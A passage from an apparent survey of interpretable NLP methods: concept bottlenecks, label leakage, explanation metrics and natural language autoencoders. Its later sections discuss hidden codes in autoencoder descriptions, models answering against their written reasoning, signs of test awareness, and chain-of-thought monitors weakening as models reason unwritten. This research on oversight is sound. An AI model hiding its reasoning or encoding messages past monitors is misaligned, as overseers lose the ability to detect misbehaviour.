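Completeness is harder to judge. The list reflects the sample of documents, so 38% of the concepts belong to science, and mathematics alone has more than 3,700. Tone has about 80 labels. The filter may also have removed some real subjects along with the incoherent clusters, and no accuracy score shows what is missing.

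Madsen and colleagues see a fixed list as a solution to the instability of sparse autoencoders, since every model trained on it uses the same concepts, which makes models easier to compare. But the list came from one run of the system, and another run could produce a different one. Cluster ratings also levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters, so a smaller number might have been just as defensible.

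### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

To train a model on these concepts, Guide Labs needed labels for its whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion chunks. Running Mistral on all of it would have been very expensive, so Guide Labs trained a much smaller concept annotator, based on an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters. It turns a chunk into an embedding and compares that with a learned embedding for each concept. Its training set had 2.3 million chunks, selected to include extra examples of rare concepts.

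The training labels are positive only. A chunk counts as an example of a concept if Mistral gave it a tag from that concept's cluster. If the chunk has no such tag, the concept may be absent, or Mistral may have omitted it. Treating every missing label as a "no" would train the annotator to reject correct concepts, but training only on the positive labels would let it fit them by assigning every concept to every chunk.

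The researchers therefore combined two losses. One rewards high scores for the concepts that a chunk is known to have. The other penalises high scores on unlabelled chunks, but less than it would if every missing label meant the concept was absent, because it treats some of those chunks as missed examples.

Missing labels also make the usual accuracy measures unreliable, because a correct concept that Mistral omitted would count as an error. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each assigned concept was to its chunk, from 1 to 5. The concepts that chunks inherited from their own tags averaged 3.50, and those that the trained annotator assigned to new chunks averaged 2.94.

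Part of this drop may come from longer lists of labels. Based on the counts of judged pairs, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk, compared with about four for the inherited labels, and the additional ones are probably weaker matches. The company counts a score of 2 or more as a success, which means only that the concept is at least minimally present. Nearly all the labels meet that standard, but an average score of 2.94 suggests that many are only loosely related to the text. Human raters scored a small sample about 0.4 points higher than the judge did.

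The judge also saw only the concepts the annotator assigned, so its scores don't measure how many relevant concepts the annotator missed. A model trained on the labels would learn from those omissions too.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

Mistral wrote the tags, rated the clusters and named them, so its ratings are weak evidence that the concepts mean anything to people. *Gated Concept Adapters* warns that generated names can sound plausible even when there is little evidence for them. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a study with human raters.

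They showed people the words that are typical of each concept, without its name. To find them, a program calculated

lift(word, concept) = P(word | concept) / P(word)

which is how much more common a word is in chunks with the concept than in all chunks. If "umpire" made up 0.2% of the words in chunks about baseball and 0.001% of all words, its lift would be 200. Very rare words were left out, since a single chance occurrence could give them a high lift.

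In the first phase, nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts from different subject areas. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses and borderline in 27%, and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

In the second phase, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted a word list, without knowing where the names came from. This phase covered only 34 concepts.

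| Origin of the name | Average rating | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| Another concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| A deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The machine-written names were better than the human-written ones, and raters gave the wrong names low ratings, which shows that they paid attention to the words. This is good evidence that the system can name a group of related words. But the 34 concepts tested are about 0.1% of the list, and the first phase suggests that a considerable minority of the groups are hard to recognise.

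The study also didn't test whether the labels on individual chunks are correct. Chunks labelled as baseball could produce a convincing word list even if a quarter of them were about cricket, because the lift only reflects what is typical of the group. Word lists also suit topics better than ways of writing. Sarcasm, for example, has few distinctive words, so people might not recognise it from a list even if the annotator detected it reliably.

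## Whether a concept score measures the concept it names

Madsen and colleagues call a concept explanation causally faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes a variable, and semantically faithful if the variable's name describes what the variable encodes. They split the two properties into five conditions. An explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

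| Condition | Requirement | Kind of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Causal |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Causal |
| Validity | The changes stay within what training prepared the model for | Causal |
| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its variable encodes | Semantic |
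| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Semantic |

A final linear layer guarantees nativeness and agreement. The layer computes the output from the concept scores, and changing one score from c_j to c_j′ changes the logit by exactly w_j(c_j′ − c_j), as the explanation predicts. Both properties would still hold if someone renamed the noise column in the lamb review "parking", because the layer never uses the names, so they are no evidence that the interpretation is correct.

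The prediction is also exact only for changes to the score itself. If someone rewrites the review so that the waiter sets the plates down gently, several scores may change at once, and the linear layer cannot predict which ones.

Validity depends on the values that people enter. C3M's corrections, for example, stay within the usual range of the training scores. Coverage is complete in a strict bottleneck and falls when a side channel also contributes to the prediction. Madsen and colleagues set numerical thresholds for agreement and coverage but not for interpretation, so designers must devise their own test for it.

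### How a language model's scores go wrong

Most of the scores in the designs so far come from a language model, either directly or as training examples for a concept layer. A common error is letting a text's overall tone influence the score for one aspect. Suppose a restaurant review complains bitterly about the waiter and mentions in passing that the soup was fine. The language model may score the food as negative because the review is hostile overall. Human raters do this too, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

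*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in twelve language models that scored essays on several traits. The models' scores for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but this is weak evidence of a halo effect because good writers tend to do well on every trait. After a statistical model removed what the writers' ability explains, the average correlation was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. For human raters, it was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and about 0.26 where their halo effect was strongest, similar to the average model. The strength of the effect varied considerably between models.

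A common precaution is to ask about one concept at a time, which is the main method in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Text Bottleneck Models also score one concept at a time, whereas BC-LLM saves money by asking ten questions in one call. Separate questions cannot remove the effect entirely, because the model still reads the whole hostile review each time.

The annotator may also infer the label and choose scores to match. If a review opens with "Worst night of my life", a language model might guess that it has one star and mark service and noise as negative, even though the customer complains only about the bill. These errors are harder to notice than random ones because they make the classifier more accurate instead of less. Methods that keep questions that improve predictions, such as Text Bottleneck Models and BC-LLM, may therefore favour questions on which the annotator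 makes this mistake. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies systematic annotator errors as a source of unfaithful concepts in image models.

Another problem is that texts often don't mention the aspect being labeled. The annotator should then answer "unknown", but ChatGPT's labels for noise in C3M were slightly less accurate than answering "unknown" every time. Some concepts can't appear in the input at all. For example, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that language models had proposed "warm to the touch" as a concept for photographs of skin lesions.

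Finally, a model's answer can depend on how the question is asked. De Santis, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 decide whether bird photographs showed attributes such as a long tail, and compared its answers with human labels for 293 attributes. Given only the attribute's name and a grid of 25 photographs, it agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time. Adding example photographs raised this to 69.5%, and showing the photographs one at a time raised it to 74.0%. Each human label came from one non-expert and is unreliable, so the differences are more informative than the percentages themselves. With text, a model asked "Is the food good?" may guess from the review's general mood, while "What does the review say about the food?" directs it to the relevant sentence.

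### Filtering out uncertain annotations

One remedy is to discard annotations when the annotator is unsure. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) does this for images. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for them in each photograph and gives a confidence score. The method keeps a concept if its confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more concepts.

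To choose λ, Li and Huai define three losses for the set of concepts kept for an image. The discriminability loss is low when the concepts resemble the image closely compared with the concepts of other classes. The coverage loss is low when they represent the whole list for the image's class, and the diversity loss is low when they differ from one another. For each loss, the program finds the smallest λ for which

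average loss on N calibration images ≤ α − (1 − α)/N

where α is a limit set in advance. It then uses the largest of the three values. If the calibration images and new images come from the same source, the expected loss on a new image is at most α.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the discriminability loss was 0.68 against a limit of 0.7. Two earlier methods had losses of 0.88 and 0.99. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for the better of the two earlier methods.

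The guarantee doesn't cover whether the annotations are correct, because none of the losses uses a human label. Adding a concept to the set, even a false one, never raises any of the three losses. Li and Huai say that the discriminability criterion rejected "yellow eyes" for a bird without them, but under their formula, only the detector's low confidence could have removed it. The filter also can't catch errors the annotator is confident about, and an annotator that has guessed the label may be very confident.

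### Training targets that contain the label

CB-LLM corrects its scores differently, and its method raises a more serious doubt about whether they measure the concepts they name. The correction step zeroes the score of every concept that belongs to a different class from the text, so the positions of the zeros in a Yelp review's training target reveal the review's class.

A concept layer that has learned only to tell positive reviews from negative ones would produce scores fairly close to its training targets without detecting any of the concepts. For a positive review, it would give every positive concept its average score and every negative concept zero, and for a negative review it would do the reverse. The units named "Delicious food" and "Engaging podcasts", along with a hundred others, would all carry the same information, the review's class. The final linear layer could then predict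 the class accurately from a handful of them.

This argument is based on the formula, and Sun and colleagues did not test it. The training also rewards the layer for matching differences between texts of the same class, so the real units probably reflect both the class and the concept. The open question is how much each contributes to a score.

Some of Sun and colleagues' examples fit the argument. For a positive review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the five largest contributions were "Engaging podcasts", "Engaging storytelling", "Quick and easy setup", "Thorough examinations" and "Interactive features". Storytelling is relevant to the review, but podcasts and examinations have little connection to it beyond being on ChatGPT's list of features of positive reviews. The accuracy results also fit the argument. The pretrained model and the concept layer are trained together on the corrected targets,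 which is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the labels, so the model could match fine-tuned RoBERTa even if the concept names meant nothing.

Other examples, such as Sun and colleagues' test of switching off "Overpriced", show that the units do respond to content. In the film model, the highest-scoring text for "Clever and unexpected humor" is a sentence mocking a film's crude slapstick. That unit seems to follow the subject of humour more than the class, although its score doesn't reflect whether the humour was clever.

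The closest experiment used bird photographs. VLG-CBM, an image model, looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which the concept belongs, so the concept is never labeled as present in other classes. De Santis, Tong and colleagues replaced its concept names with random ones such as "bird pizza" and retrained it. Its accuracy was still close to that of an ordinary network, and on average one or two concepts accounted for 95% of each decision. The researchers explain that learning a concept that is positive for only one class is nearly the same as learning the class.

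When the detector searched for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both the real and the random names. This supports the argument about CB-LLM, whose targets have the same structure. But the bird task has 200 classes while CB-LLM's tasks have 2 to 14, and CB-LLM's targets contain graded similarity scores, which may preserve more of each concept's meaning. The direct test would be to replace the 248 Yelp concepts with random words, keep their assignment to classes, and retrain CB-LLM. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the names would have contributed nothing to it.

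### Why the crowd ratings cannot settle it

Sun and colleagues asked people whether CB-LLM's units match their names. For each dataset, they took the five concepts with the highest scores and showed crowdworkers the five texts that scored highest on each. Three workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts fitted the concept's name.

| Dataset | CB-LLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
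| Yelp | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Average | 4.12 | 2.75 |

The main text describes the baseline as the bottleneck built on a language model's labels, but the appendix describes it as randomly selected texts. If the appendix is right, the average of 2.75 is not evidence about competing methods, and on film reviews CB-LLM's best examples did no better than random sentences.

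The ratings cover the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,148 concepts. More importantly, the highest-scoring texts can match the concept even when most of the score is unrelated to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unit "Good breakfast options" gives every positive review 1.0 and adds up to 0.2 if the review discusses breakfast. The five highest-scoring reviews will all praise breakfasts, and workers will rate the unit highly. But a positive review of a car mechanic also scores 1.0, and even in the highest-scoring breakfast review, five sixths of the score comes from the review being positive.

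To notice this, workers would have to see ordinary texts as well, including positive reviews that don't mention breakfast and negative reviews that do. Guide Labs' study of its concept names has a similar limitation.

In another task, workers compared two explanations of the same prediction. Half of the answers favoured CB-LLM's explanation and 29% favoured the baseline's, though the published percentages add up to only 92%. These answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed to the workers, not how faithful they were to the model.

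### Tests that can detect a misnamed score

**Human labels within each class.** The simplest test is to compare scores with human labels for the same aspect, such as CEBaB's labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. Overall agreement can mislead because customers who dislike the food usually give low ratings, so a score that tracks only the rating will often agree with the food labels. Checking agreement separately among texts with the same rating is better, because a score that encodes only the rating cannot separate three-star reviews that praise the food from those that criticise it.

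CEBaB's pairs of reviews, which differ in a single aspect, allow a stricter test. If a crowdworker changed only the service from bad to good, the service score should rise and the other three should stay about the same. If the food score also rises, it may reflect a halo effect or information about the label. Repeating this for all four aspects gives a four-by-four table of edits and scores, and changes off the diagonal show which scores respond to edits of other aspects. The test depends on careful editing, and people have to write new edits for any concept outside CEBaB's four.

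**Nonsense concepts.** Replacing the concepts with random ones shows how much accuracy the names contribute. With enough concepts, the answer can be none. Let h be a hidden state of n numbers and M a matrix of k random directions, so that the scores are s = Mh. If k is at least n, the scores normally contain all of h, and h = M†s, where M† is the pseudo-inverse. Any weighted sum of the hidden state is then also a weighted sum of the nonsense scores:

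v · h = (vM†) · s

De Santis, Tong and colleagues cite earlier work in which random words matched the accuracy of real concepts once k reached about half of n. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise concludes that accuracy gives no information about the quality of the concepts.

Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision helps. In the bird experiments, De Santis, Tong and colleagues' own method beat the random words when three to five concepts accounted for 95% of each decision. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) limits the problem by arranging the concepts in a hierarchy, so that each step of a decision uses only a few of them. With random concepts, its accuracy reached only 75%, lower than that of an ordinary flat bottleneck with the same number of concepts. Lower accuracy is better in this test.

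**Information about the label.** Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure concept leakage directly. For concept i, with true value c_i and predicted score ĉ_i, their concepts-task leakage is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty before the concept is known. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the true noise label removes 10% of the uncertainty about a review's rating and the noise score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.25. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information the concept scores carry about one another with how much the true values carry.

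In three tests on artificial data, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on both the concepts and the task. In one pair, both models were 100% accurate on both. When the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values, the first model's accuracy did not fall, but the second's ended up 67 percentage points below what the same kind of final layer achieves when trained on true values. The second model's scores were always on the correct side of the yes/no threshold, so comparing them with human labels would not have revealed the problem, which was that their exact values carried extra information that the final layer used.

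Across eight image and tabular datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the harm done by such replacements ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. Concepts-task leakage was also close to zero, as it should be, for models that pass on only yes/no scores and whose final layer learned from true concept values. Yes/no answers from a language model can still leak the label, because if the model guesses the label and answers accordingly, even a "no" carries information about it.

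The measure needs true concept values, which most text datasets lack, but for some concepts the true value is obvious. Almost no restaurant review discusses podcasts, so the true value of "Engaging podcasts" is almost useless for predicting whether a review is positive. If CB-LLM's podcast unit predicts the class of restaurant reviews well, nearly all of the unit's information about the class is leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues used the same logic when they scored "is a 4" on images without any fours.

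Low leakage is not enough by itself, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured concepts-task leakage in four kinds of image model. The ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage of 0.052, and the model that leaked most had 0.108. The energy-based model had only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information.

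## Predicting a label from a written explanation

A bottleneck can also be a written explanation. One model reads the input and writes the explanation, and a second model predicts the label from it without seeing the input. In the formula ŷ = f(g(x)), g returns text instead of k scores. This method doesn't need a predefined concept vocabulary, because the explanation can mention whatever matters in a particular case. But the second model is usually a neural network, so a reader can see the whole explanation but not how much each part of it contributed to the prediction. Text can also carry more extra information than a handful of scores, so leakage is at least as much of a concern as it is with numeric concept scores.

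### Explain first, then predict

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) presented an early pipeline of this kind. It builds on SNLI, a dataset of roughly 570,000 sentence pairs labeled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Crowdworkers wrote an explanation for each pair. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

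Camburu and colleagues trained two designs on these explanations. A joint model predicted the label from the two sentences and then wrote an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 84.0%, the same as without explanations. A pipeline wrote the explanation first and predicted the label from that alone, which lowered accuracy to 81.7%. The researchers graded 100 explanations from each design by hand. They found 64% of the pipeline's correct, against 35% of the joint model's (counting only pairs that the joint model labelled correctly). The comparison somewhat favours the pipeline, because the researchers chose its settings for explanation quality and the joint model's for accuracy.

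The pipeline works only if the explanation is enough to determine the label. The human explanations nearly always were enough, since a network predicted the label from them with 96.8% accuracy. An exception is "A woman is a person". If the first sentence is "A woman is in the park", this explanation supports entailment when the second is "A person is in the park" and contradiction when it is "There is no person in the park".

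Rajani and colleagues' CAGE (2019) used written explanations to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from the CommonsenseQA dataset. A language model trained on human explanations wrote one for each question, and a classifier chose an answer from the question and the explanation. Because the classifier also sees the question, it can ignore the explanation, so CAGE is not a strict bottleneck. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, rebuilt this design and three others with a newer language model, T5. None of the four differed significantly in accuracy from T5 without explanations.

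NILE (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020), a system for SNLI, writes a separate explanation in support of each possible label, and a classifier then chooses among the labels. Kumar and Talukdar removed training examples whose explanation copied one of the two input sentences in full. They judged NILE's explanations by whether people could recover the correct label from the explanation alone. A weakness of this test is that an explanation would pass if it only stated the correct label.

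Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared pipelines with joint models on SNLI and CoS-E, the human explanations for CommonsenseQA. The pipeline's strong results on SNLI, which has only three labels and 549,357 training examples, did not carry over to CoS-E. Explanations from the joint model predicted the correct answers better than explanations from a model trained only to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a model must also train on the labels to write good explanations, and that otherwise errors cascade because the second model can't repair a bad explanation. But a joint model's explanations can also depend on the answer it is going to give, so they may predict the answer better partly because they reveal it.

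### When the wording gives the answer away

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the label without giving a reason for it. Some of the crowdworkers who wrote explanations for e-SNLI filled in templates. They wrote "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]" for neutral pairs and "[first sentence] implies [second sentence]" for entailment. Any pair of sentences fits these templates, and the connecting words reveal the label to someone who hasn't read either sentence. Camburu and colleagues searched for such explanations, which made up 11% of the total, and had workers rewrite them.

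Sound reasons can carry the same signal. "Child does not imply daughter" is a good reason to call a pair neutral, but the words "does not imply" also mark it as neutral. The first model in a pipeline could therefore predict the label by some hidden route and generate connecting words to match, and the second model could use those words alone to recover the label. The pipeline would then be an ordinary classifier with its answer encoded in a sentence, but its accuracy would look no different from that of a pipeline that relied on the reasons.

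Discarding every explanation that reveals the label would also discard many good ones, because a good explanation often makes the answer clear. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They therefore try to measure how much an explanation helps while limiting the influence of leakage.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

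A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs. Hase and colleagues use a second language model as the observer and train it to predict the first model's label from the input, the explanation or both.

1. **Split the explanations.** If the observer can guess the label from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The others count as non-leaking.
2. **Measure the gain in each group.** The gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone.
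3. **Average the two gains equally**, whatever the size of the groups:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

In the following invented example, 60% of the explanations leak.

| Group | Share of texts | Accuracy, input only | Accuracy, input and explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 60% | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| Non-leaking | 40% | 70% | 68% | −2 |
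| All texts (raw gain) | 100% | 70% | 84.2% | +14.2 |
| Equal average (LAS) | | | | +11.5 |

The raw gain is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 2 = 14.2, and the adjusted gain is (25 − 2)/2 = 11.5. The adjustment only cuts the weight of the leaking group from 60% to 50%. The score is still positive only because of that group, since the explanations that don't reveal the label made the observer's predictions slightly worse.

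Equal weights also make the score unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97 out of 100 explanations leak, the other three determine half of the score, and changing one prediction among them moves the score by about 17 points.

Hase and colleagues scored human explanations and four designs, all built on T5.

| Who wrote the explanation, and when | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
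| Pipeline, before the label (as in CAGE) | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Pipeline, one explanation for each possible label (similar to NILE) | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Joint model, without conditioning on the label | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Joint model, for the label it had predicted | 4.3 | −1.3 |

In both kinds of design, explanations written to fit a given label scored higher than explanations written before the label. This is a reason to be careful with the measure, because a person or model that makes a decision for a bad reason and then invents a good one could be easy to simulate. The margins of error are also wide. The 6.7 on SNLI has a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way, so the design did not clearly beat people.

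Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations barely correlated with the adjusted scores, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

### What REV and RORA correct

An explanation can help an observer without adding anything new. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the statement "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" leads straight to the right answer but gives no reason for it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use such restatements as a baseline. For an explanation r, a label y and a restatement b that combines the question with the label,

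REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g and g′ are two trained models, and each term is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the label. Suppose g′ assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 from the restatement alone, and g assigns it 0.9 from the restatement plus an explanation that cold slows decay. The score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the restatement scores about 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0.

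In Chen and colleagues' tests, restatements scored quite high on leakage-adjusted simulatability and low on REV. An explanation for a wrong answer can also get a positive REV score if it supports that answer with new information, so REV does not measure accuracy.

REV's baseline causes a problem of its own, because the restatement contains the label. If g′ can already read the label from it with near certainty, even an excellent explanation has almost nothing left to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, drop the restatement and instead train the evaluating model to ignore leaking words. Their method has four steps:

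1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Small models tend to rely on shortcuts, so the words that influence its predictions most are probably leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. If an explanation contains "The answer is True", one version of it will say "The answer is False", while the facts around it mostly stay the same.
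3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions, always with the original label, and a penalty pushes it to rely only on what predicts the label equally well in every version.
4. The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), the amount by which the explanation raises the probability of the label over the question x alone.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that come with relevant facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts include that he is a person and that people can ride horses. They scored the facts alone, the facts followed by the answer, a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

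| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only RORA ranks the facts above both the restatement and the bare answer, and its score barely changes when the answer is added to the facts. Adjusted simulatability is undefined when every explanation leaks the label, because the non-leaking group is empty. RORA also ranked four language models' explanations in the same order as human raters, whereas REV ranked those of the weakest model, Flan-T5, first.

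RORA removes only the leaks that a small model can find in the words. A writer who knows the answer could also signal it through the length of the explanation or the order of the facts, and RORA might count that signal as information.

### Captions instead of pixels

Newer systems use text as the bottleneck for images. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), an existing vision-language model writes five captions for each image and is told to describe visible features such as colour and shape. A program replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral term such as "the object". RoBERTa then learns to predict the class from the captions, and the system averages its predictions over the five captions.

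The system was right on 76.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 84.3% for one of the strongest bottlenecks that use image features. The gap was larger on flowers, 84.2% against 99.2%, but the caption-based system was slightly more accurate on food. The systems use different image models, so these gaps can't be attributed to the use of captions alone.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free by construction" because the classifier receives only the censored text and the captioning model stays frozen, so it cannot learn to pass on information that suits the classifier. This prevents the two models from developing a private code, but the label can still leak if the captioning model recognises the bird. For example, if it recognises a red-winged blackbird, it might mention red shoulder patches that the photograph doesn't show, and the censoring would remove the name but leave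 the patches. The classifier would then be using the captioning model's guess at the species. Counting how often captions mention features missing from the image would show how common this is.

The researchers also corrected captions for images from the 20 classes with the most errors by adding the most important phrase for the correct class. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, which shows that the classifier responds to edits. However, a gain was to be expected, because they had ranked the phrases by how strongly each one pushes the classifier towards its class. The gain isn't evidence that the original captions were accurate.

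LangCBM, the system in *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026), also trains the model that writes the explanation. This vision-language model learns to describe visual concepts, with reinforcement learning as an optional second stage, and a small program extracts the concepts and predicts the label. The extraction step prevents some leakage, because phrasing that doesn't change the extracted concepts cannot affect the label. But if training rewards the vision-language model for correct labels, it could learn to report whichever concepts produce the right label, whether or not the image shows them. LangCBM's accuracy is high after people correct its concepts, which is useful in practice, but this doesn't rule out leakage because leaky models can also respond well to corrections.

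### Text that has to rebuild a hidden state

Natural language autoencoders put a text bottleneck inside a language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model that they want to study, at the AI company Anthropic. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state h and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state as ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, and the researchers report

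variance explained = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean hidden state)

The reconstruction score reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, where 1 is perfect. The method needs no labels or list of concepts, and the researchers used it to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

The training objective does not require descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on ordinary summaries, and they penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words.

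A code made of false statements could survive translation, however. If the verbalizer always writes "mirror" when a story is about a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned what this means, the French word for mirror would work just as well. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this general kind in small models trained on template stories, whose facts were all known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. A separately trained reconstructor given the same descriptions still depended on the true statements but hardly on the false ones, which showed that the code was a convention between the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

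Dingeto found a different problem in a published autoencoder for Qwen 2.5, an open language model. Its descriptions gave good reconstructions, but replacing a single specific claim with a false one made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist of a description, so it doesn't help much in checking a particular name or date. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens.

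Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the more general objection that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a hidden state, not that it accurately describes what the state does. For example, the Anthropic researchers found that descriptions mention being tested more often during safety tests than in normal use, and less often when a test prompt is more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the hidden state only registered that a prompt looks artificial, without any belief about being tested.

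Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several measures of usefulness over 500 training steps on Qwen3-8B. All of them improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing unwritten steps in math problems and the period when a book was written.

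In a short final stage of training, a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it does not directly check claims about the model's internal processing.

### Why visible reasoning is not a strict bottleneck

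Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles the explain-then-predict pipeline. Unlike in that pipeline, the same model also writes the answer, and it can still use the question and its own hidden states. In concept bottleneck terms, the question and hidden states form a large side channel, so the written reasoning is only one of the things that can determine the answer.

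Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out repeatedly in its reasoning that the answer to a problem was 24 and then answered 48. They had suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers to such problems during training. A second model given only the reasoning would have had no basis for answering 48.

Reading a model's written reasoning is still worthwhile because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that as pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) improves, models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Future models are therefore likely to do more of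 their reasoning outside the written text unless developers find a way to limit this.

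## Explaining an ordinary language model's decision by concepts

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, but experiments on the input can reveal it. A researcher finds the concepts in a text, changes or removes one while keeping the others the same, and records how the answer shifts. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To see how much the service matters, they change the ending to "and friendly waiter" and run the model on both versions:

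effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

Here f gives a probability for each star rating. The numbers below are invented.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| Friendly waiter | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.48 |
| Effect | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.50 | +1.23 |

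The average effect over many reviews shows how much the model relies on service in general.

### Rewriting a text or finding a similar one

To isolate the effect of a concept such as service, Gat and colleagues have ChatGPT rewrite a review, telling it which concept to change and which to leave alone. If they instead compared existing reviews with good and bad service, the difference in ratings could partly reflect the food, since restaurants with rude waiters may also serve worse food.

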